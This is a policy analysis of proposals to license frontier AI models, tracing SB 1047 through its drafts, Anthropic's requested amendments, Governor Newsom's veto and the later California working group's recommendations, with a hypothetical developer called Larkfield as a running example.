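The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology), describing the lobbying itself as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. They predicted that licensed companies would dismiss outside critics as too uninformed to judge AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) worried that people who wanted power would try to get onto the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

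Altman and the two senators tried to address this in their licensing plans, Altman with an exemption for start-ups and the senators with conflict-of-interest rules. The compute thresholds in later bills also spare most start-ups. But Howard's point still applies, because a new company would need a licence exactly when its model became good enough to compete with the leaders.

Altman's motives are poor evidence for or against licensing. A company may support a rule because it hurts rivals, because it's a good rule, or both. If he had supported licensing to protect a valuable advantage over rivals, his change of position by 2025 would be odd, unless he had concluded that having no rule was even better.

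Regulatory capture is most serious where somebody can refuse permission, so it is an argument against licences and, if the state accredits only a few auditors, against certificates. A self-applied ban has no gatekeeper to capture. The weakness of frameworks is that the company writes its own standards. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who asks readers to imagine a bank's chief executive telling Congress that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering. Juries are much harder for developers to capture, which favours liability, although a rich company can survive a lawsuit that would ruin a small one.

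### Open models

Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote his essay as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that an AI model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never be used to cause harm. If a regulator insists on that guarantee, the developer can only keep the model private and sell access through a narrow, supervised service. Howard argues that the few people inside the company would then have a far more powerful tool than everyone outside it.

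Howard thinks restricting access through licensing would be a shame but bearable if AI stays a fairly ordinary technology. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, he thinks the gap between insiders and outsiders would become dangerous. Governments and rich companies would train their own models, criminals would steal or extort copies, and ambitious people would seek jobs that give them access. Licensing would then concentrate power and make a catastrophe more likely. Howard would rather spread access widely, so that security researchers and biologists everywhere could use the best models to find threats and defend against them.

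Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would also fail to achieve its purpose, because malicious developers would ignore it and training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. Licensing would delay malicious developers by "a few years" at most. They also argued that it would leave thousands of products dependent on a handful of models, so one security flaw would affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere.

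Kapoor and Narayanan's objections partly conflict, because if developers can easily evade the rule, it won't give the licensed companies much of a monopoly. The evasion and monopoly claims are compatible only if honest competitors obey the rule and dishonest ones don't. That is possible, but it is a narrower argument than the one they make.

Falcon is also a poor example of what the licensing bills would have covered. Its 384 A100 chips, running at full speed for 60 days, would have performed about 6×10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a licence limited to the largest models might be more feasible, though they doubt that governments could enforce it without extraordinary powers. Howard thought enforcement would require surveillance of every computer, since volunteers could pool their gaming machines to train a model. Astral Codex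 Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that kind of objection to tracking AI chips. For now, a run of 10^26 operations is far easier in a data centre with thousands of specialised chips than on home computers, and a data centre is hard to hide.

The more important dispute is whether openness helps defenders as much as attackers. It often does in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw can send a fix to every user within days. Biology has no equivalent, so Howard suggests securing the laboratories and DNA printers instead, and admits this could be a big job. Developers also cannot rely on the safeguards in an open model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that determined users can strip them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

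Howard proposes regulating use. He argues that a model does nothing until someone connects it to something, so the law should apply to the hospital or power company that uses it. In a later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he separates "release", meaning handing over the weights and code, from "deployment", meaning running a system that uses them, and says only deployment would need rules. The weakness is that rules for such organizations would not cover a person who downloads a model to make a weapon, and that person may be beyond the reach of any court.

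A licensing requirement can make open release almost impossible, as the Center for AI Policy's bill would have done. A ban that developers apply to themselves restricts open release nearly as much, because a developer that publishes a model's weights is responsible for uses it can't monitor or stop. Howard has few objections to transparency and compares disclosure about models and datasets to nutrition labels.

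Howard wants the person who misuses a tool to be liable, not its maker, unless the maker was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. That exception is broader than it sounds. Brookings notes that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and that ordinary negligence law may already allow such a verdict. A developer that releases its weights can't revoke a customer's access or install a new safeguard on other people's copies, so it could face more risk in court than a company that keeps its weights private.

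### Ignorance

A licensing officer has to approve or reject each application, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to decide. Gary Marcus proposed following the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which judges a fixed chemical that a company has tested on patients with a particular illness. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* describes several differences that weaken the comparison. An AI product is hard to define because developers keep adjusting the model and customers connect it to other software. Its harms involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can assign them sensible probabilities. The risks may also spread from one system to others.

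Ho and co-authors (2024) extended the worry beyond licensing to disclosure, registration and auditing, and asked whether each of the four was technically possible and whether a government could run it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a measurable standard involves value judgements and may sometimes be technically impossible. An agency without a good test could refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones, and its approval might reassure the public more than it should.

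One reply is that if neither the company nor the government can tell whether a model is dangerous, letting the company release it is also a gamble, and the public shares the losses. Mark and Scher would require developers to make a case for safety before development begins. A licensing rule can also produce the missing knowledge, because companies have a stronger reason to develop good tests if they can't sell anything until they have run them. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government decision based on them, and their objection is to applying it "simplistically".

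Howard preferred to wait and learn. "We have time", he wrote in 2023, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. AI has since advanced so quickly that the forecast is hard to defend. This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't make the tests any better.

Critics sometimes exaggerated how much certainty a bill demanded. SB 1047 required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty, yet opponents complained that developers would have to prove every possible use safe. Still, uncertainty may be a bigger problem under a ban that developers apply to themselves than under licensing, because they have to guess whether they comply instead of getting an official answer.

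A government needs less knowledge to require disclosure, but it still needs some. *AI Regulation*, an earlier version of the article by Ho and co-authors, notes that a law may ask for information nobody can collect, and that an agency needs experts to check what it receives. Stanford HAI therefore favours adverse-event reports and outside audits under government oversight, which let officials learn about the risks without having to predict everything.

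Liability postpones the hardest judgement until someone has been harmed. A jury can then examine an actual accident, along with whatever the developer knew and wrote down before the release. This helps the developer less, because it has to choose its safeguards beforehand. A developer that can't tell how dangerous its model is also can't tell what a jury will later consider reasonable.

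## How did SB 1047 change from draft to draft?

SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, originally left decisions about training and release to the developer. In June a committee added a rule that would eventually have blocked releases without an auditor's certificate, but the final text omitted it. The version history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended texts between 20 March and 22 August. Both houses had passed the last version by 29 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

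### A safety judgement before training

The California Legislature's 8 April text kept the structure of the March version. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so that developers with more efficient methods could not avoid the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which analysed the March version, asked who would decide which benchmarks counted for this comparison.

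Before training such a model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause a critical harm, such as a biological attack with mass casualties, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model of this kind. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and consider what outside experts could make the model do with further training.

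A developer that made the determination certified it to the new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that couldn't make it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards, much like the frontier AI frameworks of later laws. It also could not start training the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it had to add safeguards and could not release the model widely while an unreasonable risk remained.

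The easiest way to qualify was to show that the new model would do worse on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model that was plainly safe or already had a determination. Larkfield's model is more capable than GPT-4, so the company could not have used this route and would probably have taken the longer one. Suppose again that its tests showed the model giving useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen more infectious. Larkfield itself would have judged whether its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

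Larkfield could have trained and released the model without the division's approval or any response from the state. The attorney general had to sue if he had reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield was breaking the law, and a court could fine the company even if nobody had been hurt. The court could issue an injunction or order Larkfield to delete the model only after actual harm or because of an imminent threat to public safety. This draft relied on developers to certify their own models and to apply its ban on training and release to themselves.

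The division's power came mainly from its guidance. A developer without a determination had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the division's own standards, industry best practice and practices that academic or non-profit experts generally recognised. Although officials could not refuse a particular model, they could write a standard that its developer was unable to meet.

### The catch-22

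A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that this would prevent anyone from training frontier models. A company finds out what a model can do by training and testing it, so the coalition said a company that had to judge a model safe before training it could never start.

The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required a developer to assess whether it could make a positive safety determination. A developer that couldn't make one could still train the model after putting the safeguards in place. The committee expected most developers of such powerful models to be in this position.

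The committee was right that the bill did not make the determination a condition of training, but the coalition had reason to doubt its usefulness. A sworn forecast of what an untrained model could do would have given the state little information. The bill partly allowed for this by forgiving a developer's good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until meeting the other duties.

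The coalition would have had a stronger argument if it had focused on the duty to refrain from risky training, which could stop a developer from starting to train a model and depended on a forecast. But a developer had to refrain only if it thought an unreasonable risk remained after all its precautions.

### The exemption and the cost floor

In the second half of April, Wiener replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". Developers could still decide before training whether a model qualified, but they no longer had to. In a letter of 8 May, the software trade association SIIA (2024), the Chamber and eight other groups called this "a distinction without a difference". They were largely right, because the two definitions matched and a developer without the exemption had the same duties as one without a determination.

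Other spring amendments had more effect, though the coalition disliked some of them even more. The attorney general could now choose whether to sue, but courts could award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's first amended text, dated 5 June, then narrowed it considerably. A model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The amendments also removed the performance-based test, so a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power would have been covered in April but not in June.

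To qualify for the exemption, a developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, instead of ruling out the possibility. Because AI models are unpredictable, the new standard was easier to meet than the old one. Wiener also postponed the fines, which courts could impose only for violations from 2026 onwards.

Developers of open models had objected to the shutdown duty because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that the June text exempted models whose copyright licence the owner had not granted "on a discretionary basis". Anyone may accept an open model's standard licence, so the developer would not have had to be able to shut down those copies.

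Despite these changes, the developer still judged its own model and could go ahead if the state did nothing.

### The auditor's certificate

On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the catch-22 complaint. It quoted the Chamber at length and agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. It then abolished the exemption. The committee thought it made little sense for a bill that treated very large models as inherently risky to excuse some of them. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

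The committee also objected to the word "refrain", citing a dictionary to show that it might only require a developer to try its best not to release a dangerous model. Its amendments prohibited a developer from using a covered model commercially or publicly, or making it available for such use, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model could cause or enable a critical harm. The amendment may have changed less than it seemed to, because the Senate committee had already described the old wording as a prohibition in April, but it did remove a possible defence for developers.

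The same June amendments loosened the bill in two ways. They deleted the duty to refrain from risky training, so although a developer still needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk, no provision directly prohibited it from starting such training. They also required developers to "consider" official guidance instead of implementing it.

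Amendments to SB 1047 tightened the part that mattered most for pre-approval by adding an auditor's certificate, which developers would have needed from 2028. Under the earlier drafts, a developer could have released its model unless a court stopped it. The certificate requirement would have made the developer hold the model back even if the auditor gave no answer.

The auditor's certificate would have covered all of a developer's duties under the bill's main section, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To certify Larkfield's compliance, an auditor would have had to agree that the pathogen problem was under control, and an agency would make much the same judgment before granting a licence. The audit provisions set no deadline for the auditor and gave a rejected developer no appeal. But they did not stop the developer from trying another auditor, and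 it is harder to get a second opinion when an agency refuses a licence.

Compulsory audits had been under discussion since the spring, when the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The institute wanted audits by either the division or firms the division had certified, and said that big technology companies should not assess themselves.

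This made the division more powerful. It would accredit auditors for three years at a time and, from 2027, set the compute threshold, though it could not change the $100 million cost floor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the division could now decide both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The committee put a five-member board in charge of the division, with one seat each for academia, industry and the open-source community.

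The committee was less sure how to handle fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible, but the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, while OpenAI's advice implied that around 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour. The bill would have let the division revise the fine-tuning threshold too.

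### Anthropic's letter

The AI developer Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company agreed that AI might soon help people cause catastrophes and that private firms had too little incentive to prevent this. It objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sues a developer for heavy penalties over its precautions before any harm has occurred.

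Anthropic argued mainly from its own experience. It had been the first company to adopt a policy of the kind the bill would require. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining that policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company concluded that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency that prescribed them would probably make mistakes.

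Anthropic proposed, in effect, to replace the bill's ban on risky releases with transparency and liability. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but each could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

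In its letter, Anthropic argued that developers should bear responsibility for misuse because they can train their models to refuse. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, since the manufacturer couldn't have prevented it. Anthropic thought that AI developers, because they can train for refusal, had a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them. The Chamber's coalition thought liability should instead rest with the user who intended the harm.

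Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which is a weakness of the bargain. Larkfield, with revenue of $800 million a year, might survive a lawsuit for $500 million, the bill's damage threshold. It could not come close to paying for a pandemic, so a pandemic ten times worse would give it no more financial reason to be careful. Anthropic's exception for imminent risks would help only if officials learned of the danger in time.

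### The August amendments

On 15 August, Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests as the bill went through the Appropriations Committee. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The most visible change eliminated the Frontier Model Division. The amendments gave three of its tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They also expanded the supervising board from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity.

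The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that reached the governor.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on missing, ignored or false protocols and imminent catastrophes | Fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat; injunctions for any breach |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
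| Let the state raise the compute threshold but not lower it | State can move it either way |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Make developers publish their protocols, with redactions | Accepted |
| Set a fine-tuning floor of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million |
| Drop uniform prices for models and cloud computing | Accepted |
| Drop the rule that cloud companies must check large customers | Refused |
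| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |

The final text was more lenient than Anthropic had suggested toward a developer that lied about its protocol. Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce the law against such a developer even if nobody was hurt. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a judge to order the developer to comply, but could seek the large fines only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

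The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Reasonable assurance required a developer to have good grounds to believe that its model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer could comply even if its model later turned out to be dangerous. Because reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, developers could look to past cases for some guidance. The bill also listed factors for judges to consider, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similar models.

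The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have made no immediate difference at Larkfield's prices. The company paid $150 million for 2×10^26 operations, so reaching the existing fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations would cost $22.5 million. The floor would have protected smaller companies against later changes. If the agency lowered the compute threshold, or the price of computing fell by more than half, a developer that spent under $10 million on fine-tuning would still have had no duties under the bill. Calvin stressed that no agency could change the $10 million figure.

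The requirement to publish protocols was the change that most resembled the later transparency laws. Instead of sending their protocols to the division, developers now had to publish them, with redactions for safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the attorney general a full copy on request. Outside researchers could then have compared companies' protocols. Such comparisons also mattered for liability, because a court could take an inferior protocol as a sign of carelessness.

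On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

### The text that reached the governor

The final text, which both houses of the California Legislature passed at the end of August, kept the ban on risky releases but changed its wording. The June version barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it *can* cause or enable a critical harm. In the final version, the risk had to be that it *will* cause or *materially* enable one. The June ban might have covered a model that gave a terrorist slightly better information than a library, but the final ban probably would not have.

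The ban became wider in another respect. The June version applied to commercial or public use, while the final version applied to any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. It therefore covered a company that kept a dangerous model to itself and used it to write its own software. The exception for evaluation also addressed a smaller problem. Anthropic had pointed out in its July letter that a developer might not be allowed to give a model to outside testers until it had tested the model.

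The ban did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful the developer had been. A judge would probably have considered the developer's precautions when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable, but the bill left this unclear.

#### What happened to the certificate

The requirement for an auditor's certificate had disappeared. Developers would instead have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the report and show the attorney general the full report on request. The auditor had to identify any violations and could recommend improvements, but as Anthropic observed in its August letter, developers did not have to follow the recommendations. A bad report would have embarrassed Larkfield and given the attorney general evidence, but it would not have stopped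 the release.

The certificate was probably gone from the bill after the Assembly amended it again in early July. In its seven-page letter of 23 July, Anthropic objected to details as small as the reporting deadline but did not mention a certificate. The company is unlikely to have overlooked a rule that let an auditor block its products. Calvin also describes the text before the August amendments as requiring developers to submit audit reports.

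The date of the first audits, by contrast, moved earlier. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave it as 2028 in mid-August, but the final text required audits from the start of 2026. The state had until the start of 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first auditors might have had to rely on the best practices of a profession that hardly existed.

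#### Injunctions without harm

The August amendments limited fines, but the final text appears to give the attorney general more freedom to seek injunctions. In April and early June, the bill allowed injunctions only after harm or because of an imminent threat. The final text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies for any violation. Calvin said this brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only if the wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Anthropic said the provision could lead to overreach, because the attorney general could use it to enforce the whole bill before anyone was hurt.

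Both descriptions are fair. The attorney general could have gone to court earlier than the old wording allowed, but would still have had to persuade a judge that something serious was at stake. Larkfield's pathogen problem might have been enough, but a late audit report would not have been.

### Larkfield's maximum fines

In April, SB 1047 set the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. The percentages stayed the same through the final text, but from 5 June they applied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices.

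Larkfield spent $150 million on computing power. If it also spent $50 million on data, preliminary experiments and other non-wage development costs, the April base would be $200 million and the later base $150 million.

| Draft | Cost base | First violation | Each later violation | Fine possible without harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million | Yes |
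| 5 June | $150 million | $15 million | $45 million | Yes, from 2026 |
| Final text | $150 million | $15 million | $45 million | No |

The new base lowered the fines by a quarter in this example, and by more for a company that spent heavily on experiments. It also made the fines easier to calculate, because a court can look up the price of cloud computing. Under the old base, developers could have argued at length about which data and equipment belonged to which model.

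The last column matters more. Suppose Larkfield released its model without writing a proper protocol and nobody was harmed. Under the June draft, it could have been fined up to $15 million, and up to $45 million if it did the same with its next model. Under the final text, it would have paid nothing unless the violation amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. If there was harm, the fine would have been added to any damages. Even the $45 million maximum is less than 6 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue, so in a catastrophe the damages would have been the greater threat.

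### Was SB 1047 a licence?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the June draft created a licensing regime. That was right only in the sense that a private auditor, not an official, would have approved releases. Developers would still have needed approval, much as drivers in some states need their cars to pass inspection at an approved private garage to use the road.

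The June draft therefore in effect required a licence for releases from 2028 onwards. It required no one's permission for earlier releases or for training.

The description of SB 1047 as a licence fits the other drafts less well. The Chamber's coalition argued in the spring that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models, but developers could have trained them under the safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener on 2 August predicting "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw substantial problems in how the bill was constructed. A law can be costly, vague or badly designed without being a licence, and these objections would apply to many rules that let a company act first and hold it responsible afterward.

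The critics have a better argument, based on how companies behave when a standard is unclear. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April that the bill used the word "reasonable" so often that developers might struggle to interpret it, and the August amendments added more uses. A cautious developer might have treated the state's guidance as binding and waited for a favourable audit before each release. The agency and the auditors would then have had some of the influence of a licensing office without its formal power. Anthropic had a similar worry about the final text, because auditors would have had to assess "reasonable care" under rules written by the state.

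That influence would have had limits, because a developer that thought the guidance was wrong could have released its model anyway and defended the decision in court. Under the final text, only a judge could have kept Larkfield's model off the market, at the attorney general's request. Neither the agency nor an auditor could have blocked it by refusing approval or failing to reply. The attorney general would have received Larkfield's protocol before training began, but the company's formal statement about the model's dangers would not have been due until 30 days after the model was first used.

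## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and what did the governor's experts recommend?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the previous 30 days he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including ones on political deepfakes, watermarks and health insurers' use of AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He evidently had no general objection to regulating the technology. On the day of the veto, he also asked three academics to study frontier models and help the state design better safeguards.

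### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

The governor was right that a model's size is a weak proxy for its risk. President Biden's executive order had partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. But that is a reason for a law to cover more models. Until June, SB 1047 had covered efficient models likely to perform as well as a very large one, and the amendments that narrowed the bill made it more open to the governor's criticism.

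Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions, or handled sensitive data. He said it therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Under SB 1047, Larkfield would have had the same duties whether a restaurant used its model to correct the spelling on menus or a power company used it to run its grid.

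That is less unreasonable than it sounds, because the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole. Larkfield would have written one safety protocol, and the restaurant's menus would not have added to that work. Considering where a system is used makes sense when it might wrongly deny someone a loan or medical treatment. It helps much less with deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to make a pathogen more infectious can ask for help in an ordinary chat window.

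Newsom also complained that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, and he wanted a law that could adapt. SB 1047 was partly adaptable because the state could have changed its compute threshold, though not its cost floor.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on many points. He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, that the state should have "proactive guardrails", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also thought California might need to legislate alone if Congress did nothing. A legislator could have drafted something close to SB 1047 from these points. The blogger thezvi remarked that the bill mostly required developers to have, disclose and follow a safety policy, although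 this leaves out the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

### Which objections Newsom adopted

In his veto message, Newsom raised two of the objections that had been made to the licensing proposals. He worried that the bill might curtail innovation, and he doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write good rules. He did not mention free speech, prior restraint, regulatory capture or open models. He also did not call the bill a licensing scheme, a description that would have been hard to defend after the legislature removed the auditor's certificate.

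Newsom also rejected the central idea of permissionless innovation, that the law should wait for harm to appear. Some critics of licensing would have welcomed his emphasis on deployment. Jeremy Howard, for example, had argued for regulating the hospital or power company that uses a model. But they would have liked his complaint that the bill left out small models much less, because a law covering those would reach the start-ups and university researchers they most wanted to leave alone.

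Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, summed up the governor's complaints as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said he would have welcomed the criticisms while the bill could still be amended.

Newsom's two complaints don't make a strong case for a veto. Both can be true, because a law can burden harmless uses of large models and still miss dangerous small ones. But Wiener pointed out that companies building extremely powerful systems still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, so the public didn't have the bill's partial protection or a better law. The "false sense of security" objection also applies to almost any law with a threshold, including SB 53, which Newsom signed a year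 later.

A veto message is a public justification and may omit some of the governor's reasons. Earlier that month, Newsom had said in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill whose outcome depends on who called last and how persuasive they were.

### The working group

The three academics were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had opposed SB 1047 in an op-ed, and Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

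*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists reviewers from both sides of the licensing debate, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047; Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on licensing; and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing that same year. The governor's expert group published the draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

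### Rules that produce evidence

The experts warned that a government acting on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for better evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* had similarly argued in February 2025 that a government that wants evidence-based policy must first help people identify and study the risks. Their reasoning weakens Newsom's third complaint, because SB 1047's published protocols, audits and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted to see first.

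*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also argues that legislators can use tests, simulations and history as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

Most of the experts' historical examples concern industries that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public campaigns that cast doubt on the harm. When Congress acted in the 1960s, the companies successfully lobbied to limit the warning on each packet to one mild line. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies more than $200 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company told the public such projections were speculative.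 The experts concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check those disclosures. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

The governor's experts saw the early internet's history as a reason to act while a technology's design is still easy to change. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. Researchers had known for years about the weaknesses it exploited. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, it was too late to change its basic design.

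They also described some regulatory successes, which fit their recommendations less well. Seat belts save an estimated 8,900 American lives a year, and pesticide rules and building codes have let farmers and builders prosper. But the government made seat belts compulsory, American companies generally have to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and builders usually need a permit. These examples support mandatory standards, and in two cases pre-approval, more than they support disclosure.

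### What the experts recommended

The experts recommended disclosure partly because companies were telling the public so little. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave average scores of 47 percent for openness about their models' risks, 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for openness about the models' effects after release. The experts wanted more information about all three, and about training data, security and tests before release. They preferred publication to confidential reports because journalists, academics and campaigners often spot harm before officials do. Since companies already produce much of the information for their own use, publishing it should cost them little.

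Newsom had not mentioned free speech, but the experts advised keeping disclosure rules factual and light enough to survive a First Amendment challenge.

A developer can disclose only what it knows, so the experts also called for **third-party assessment**. Thousands of outside researchers can find problems that a company's own staff would miss. But many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and someone who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The experts supported a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who test models in good faith. They valued assessors with no commercial ties to the developer, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit by an auditor the developer hired and paid.

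**Whistleblower protection** would cover cases that disclosure and outside testing cannot. Suppose an engineer finds out that Larkfield skipped the pathogen tests it had promised in its published protocol. That may not be illegal, and most existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. The experts suggested that legislators consider protecting such reports, and perhaps covering contractors as well as employees. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed protecting anyone who disclosed a risk to public safety, even if the company had broken neither the law nor its own policy.

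For **incident reporting**, the experts recommended starting with a short list of serious harms, so that trivial reports wouldn't bury important ones, and widening it later. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Officials would pass each report to whichever agency understood the subject. The experts also suggested that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary. This exemption fits poorly with the other recommendations, because even thorough tests can miss harms that incident reports would reveal.

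The experts largely agreed with the governor about using model size as a threshold. They thought legislators should use training compute, if at all, as a first filter, and should let officials replace the measure when it stopped working. The European Union's AI Act does something similar. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but lets the regulator consider other signs, such as whether a model has 10,000 business users. The experts did not develop Newsom's preferred alternative of rules for high-risk settings, and they classed comments about particular applications of AI as outside their scope.

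### Pre-approval and liability

The experts took no position on licensing. They wanted developers to publish test results before releasing a model, but did not say what should happen if the results were alarming. Under a law with only their recommendations, Larkfield could publish a finding that its model helps people make pathogens more infectious and still release the model.

The report discusses liability only briefly. It suggests that insurance could encourage companies to consider the harm they might cause. It describes courts as the default when no specific rules exist, and predicts that companies with good, open safety practices would face fewer lawsuits.

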